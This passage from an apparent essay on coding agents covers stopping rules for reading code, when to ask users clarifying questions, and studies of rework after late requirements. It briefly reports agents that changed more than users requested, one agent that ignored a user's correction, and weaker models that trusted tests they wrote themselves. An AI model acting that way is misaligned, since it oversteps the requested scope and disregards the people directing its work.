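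Predicting a test result is harder to fake, because running the program checks the prediction. Before editing, an agent could predict what a function will return for a given input, then run it. A wrong prediction reveals a misunderstanding before it affects any code. After the edit to `floatformat`, an agent that predicted "0.00" for the input 0.0000 and then ran the function would have seen a crash instead.

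The agent still has to choose an input that would reveal gaps in its understanding, because a correct prediction on an easy one may only make it more confident. *SWE-Journey* (2026) describes weaker models that missed the important code, passed a test they had written themselves, and became sure they were working in the right place. There seems to be no published trial of prediction as a stopping rule for coding agents.

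A reading budget limits how much the agent can read, regardless of its confidence. The GPT-5 guide gives an example with at most two tool calls, for developers who want a fast answer even if it may not be fully correct. If the model needs more time, it reports its findings and open questions to the user. A budget that small would have been useless for django-11138, but a larger one could have saved the agent that investigated pylint's configuration until it ran out of steps.

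Fixed rules can also become outdated as models change. A prompt in the code editor Cursor told models to be thorough and get the full picture. This helped older models, but on small tasks it made GPT-5 search repeatedly for information it already had. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* instead advises developers to describe the goal, the constraints and the criteria for success, and let the model choose how to get there. This approach relies on the model to judge when it has enough information.

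For an edit whose mistakes could reach users, the questions about callers and tests seem the most useful of the five, provided the agent has to show where it found the answers. The agent can then test some of those answers by making predictions. For a small edit with good tests, the agent can often just say what it will change and try it.

### When the user has the missing information

An agent can't discover a preference by reading if it exists only in the user's head. Benchmarks mostly hide this problem because their task descriptions are unusually complete. *RealSWE* (Lee, 2026) found that 88% of real prompts only state the problem, sometimes with a little extra context, compared with 7% of benchmark tasks. Rewriting benchmark tasks to resemble real requests lowered seven models' resolve rates by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

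The same experiments indicate that an agent should ask about the desired behavior and the reason for the change, since including these improved results significantly. Including details of the user's computer and steps to reproduce the bug did not, perhaps because agents can often work these out for themselves.

Agents rarely ask for clarification. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects about 18,000 sessions that developers chose to share. In the Claude Code turns analyzed, agents asked 3.4% of the time, while users corrected them, rejected their work or reported a failure 45.7% of the time. Many of those failures were ordinary bugs that a question would not have prevented. In one session, though, the agent had the information but didn't use it, and kept changing the wrong animation setting even after the user had corrected it.

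In the survey of developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% of respondents said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested.

An agent can weigh the value of asking a question as it weighs the value of reading a file, but interrupting a person is usually more disruptive. Suppose asking takes 5 units of effort, and there is a 30% chance that the user wants something other than what the agent has assumed. If redoing the work would take 10 units, asking saves an expected 3, which is less than the 5 it takes, so the agent should state its assumption and continue. If redoing the work would take 50, asking saves an expected 15 and is worthwhile.

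OpenAI's advice has moved toward this kind of distinction. One prompt in the GPT-5 guide tells the model never to hand a task back because of uncertainty, and not to ask the user to confirm assumptions, since it can always adjust later. The GPT-6.2 guide still favors continuing, but it allows questions about major changes of scope and decisions that belong to the user. It also describes a tool that lets the model send a question and work on something else until the answer arrives, so asking delays the work less.

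Agents also have to know whom to ask and when to stop asking. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, a benchmark set in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. For each task, the agent has to collect requirements from about six colleagues and resolve contradictions between them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed nearly two-thirds of the individual tests, but completed only 7 and 8 of the 101 tasks, respectively. These tasks also require coding, testing and a handover note, so poor questions may account for only some of the failures.

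### Requirements that arrive after coding starts

Even an agent that asks good questions won't learn everything at the start. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reconstructed programming tasks from real conversations with agents. In 87.6% of the tasks, at least one requirement drew on something the user wrote after the opening message.

In September 2026, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues published a study of how much of their own code agents rework after these late requirements. They kept the 3,553 of 5,851 SWE-chat sessions in which they could reliably reconstruct the agents' edits, and replayed those edits to see what code existed when each new requirement arrived. *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports that agents deleted or replaced an average of 57.5 lines of their own code in the five edits after a late requirement. After comparable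 edits in the same sessions with no new requirement, the average was 29.4 lines.

Late requirements were associated with about twice as much rework (ratio 1.96, 95% interval 1.31 to 2.82). About three-quarters of the lost lines had survived at least three earlier edits, so the agent was no longer adjusting most of them.

This result comes from far fewer than 3,553 sessions. Pipeline Mag's *Requirements After the First Edit Cost Coding Agents Double* (2026) reports 921 late requirements in 402 usable sessions, and the main comparison covers 452 of those requirements. The method also counted some moved or reformatted lines as deleted. When the edits were matched differently, the ratio fell to 1.66 and the interval just included the value for no difference.

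The paper also reports an experiment with 25 tasks, in which agents received one constraint either at the start or in a second round. Agents that received it late rewrote 9.3 lines in the second round, compared with 0.1 for the others. The design made this gap almost inevitable, because agents that already knew the constraint had nothing new to do. Over both rounds, one of the two models rewrote slightly less code when it learned the constraint late. The final code passed 92.9% of tests with late disclosure and 95.0% with early disclosure, so the delay did little harm on these small tasks.

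Telling agents that a requirement was coming, without saying what it was, made no measurable difference to how much code they rewrote.

Whether agents could avoid this rework by asking first depends on why the requirements were late. *The 2× Rework Tax* classifies 82% of them as preferences and 16% as reactions to what the agent had built. It interprets the preferences as things users could have stated earlier, and recommends that agents ask for constraints before editing. But a person may not be aware of a preference until they see something that violates it, and the classification doesn't separate such preferences from those the user could have stated at the start.

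An agent should ask about constraints the user probably already knows, such as which older versions the software must support. For the look of a page or the flow of a new feature, showing the user a rough version may get a more useful answer than asking a question. If the agent builds the rough version in a separate copy of the code and expects to throw it away, it has little reason to read every caller first.
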